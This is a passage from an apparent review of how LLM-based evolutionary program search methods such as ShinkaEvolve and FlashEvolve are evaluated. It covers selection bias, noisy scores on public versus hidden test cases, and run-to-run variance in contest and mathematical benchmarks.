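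The winners' validation scores also fell when the team evaluated them ten times, which suggests selection bias. Retesting the top fifth of candidates more thoroughly before choosing among them produced a much better agent program, about as good as taking a majority vote over ten answers. Hu and Tang cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which evolved agent programs didn't consistently outperform extra attempts using the same amount of computation.

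A program's score can be inexact even when its code is deterministic. The scores of RLDiscover's programs varied with the training seeds, and even a repeatable score can depend on the choice of test cases.

*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of evolving programs for 40 past programming contests. Each search used a few public test cases, and hidden cases determined the final score. The best average score, 1,560 points, came from a search that wrote a program, revised it five times in response to its test results, and then started again from the problem statement. Revising a single program throughout scored 1,458, writing many independent programs and keeping the best scored 1,426, and a version of the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve scored 1,402. Luck on the public cases can still lead to a worse choice. Picking the final program on five of them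 instead of 50 lowered the score by 10 to 35 points, which is small compared with the 134-point advantage of revising with fresh starts over keeping the best of many unrevised programs.

Selection bias can also enter when researchers develop a method. FlashEvolve, the team's own version of the revision strategy, led the keep-the-best approach by 116 points overall. It led by 260 points on the ten contests the team had used during development and by 67 on the other 30, and the 67-point lead could be due to chance.

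Even exact scores don't make algorithms easy to rank, because runs still differ. According to Xu and colleagues, three runs of each method on all 40 contests can detect differences of about 61 points, which wasn't enough to distinguish FlashEvolve from the search that repeatedly restarted. On the mathematical problems, Gideoni and colleagues found that a simple method, which repeatedly shows the model some earlier programs without favouring the best ones, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), however, reports that favouring better programs as parents clearly outperformed random search on circle packing. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so their comparison can't settle the disagreement. They also found that ShinkaEvolve reached its published circle-packing result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints,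 and in one of three without the hints.
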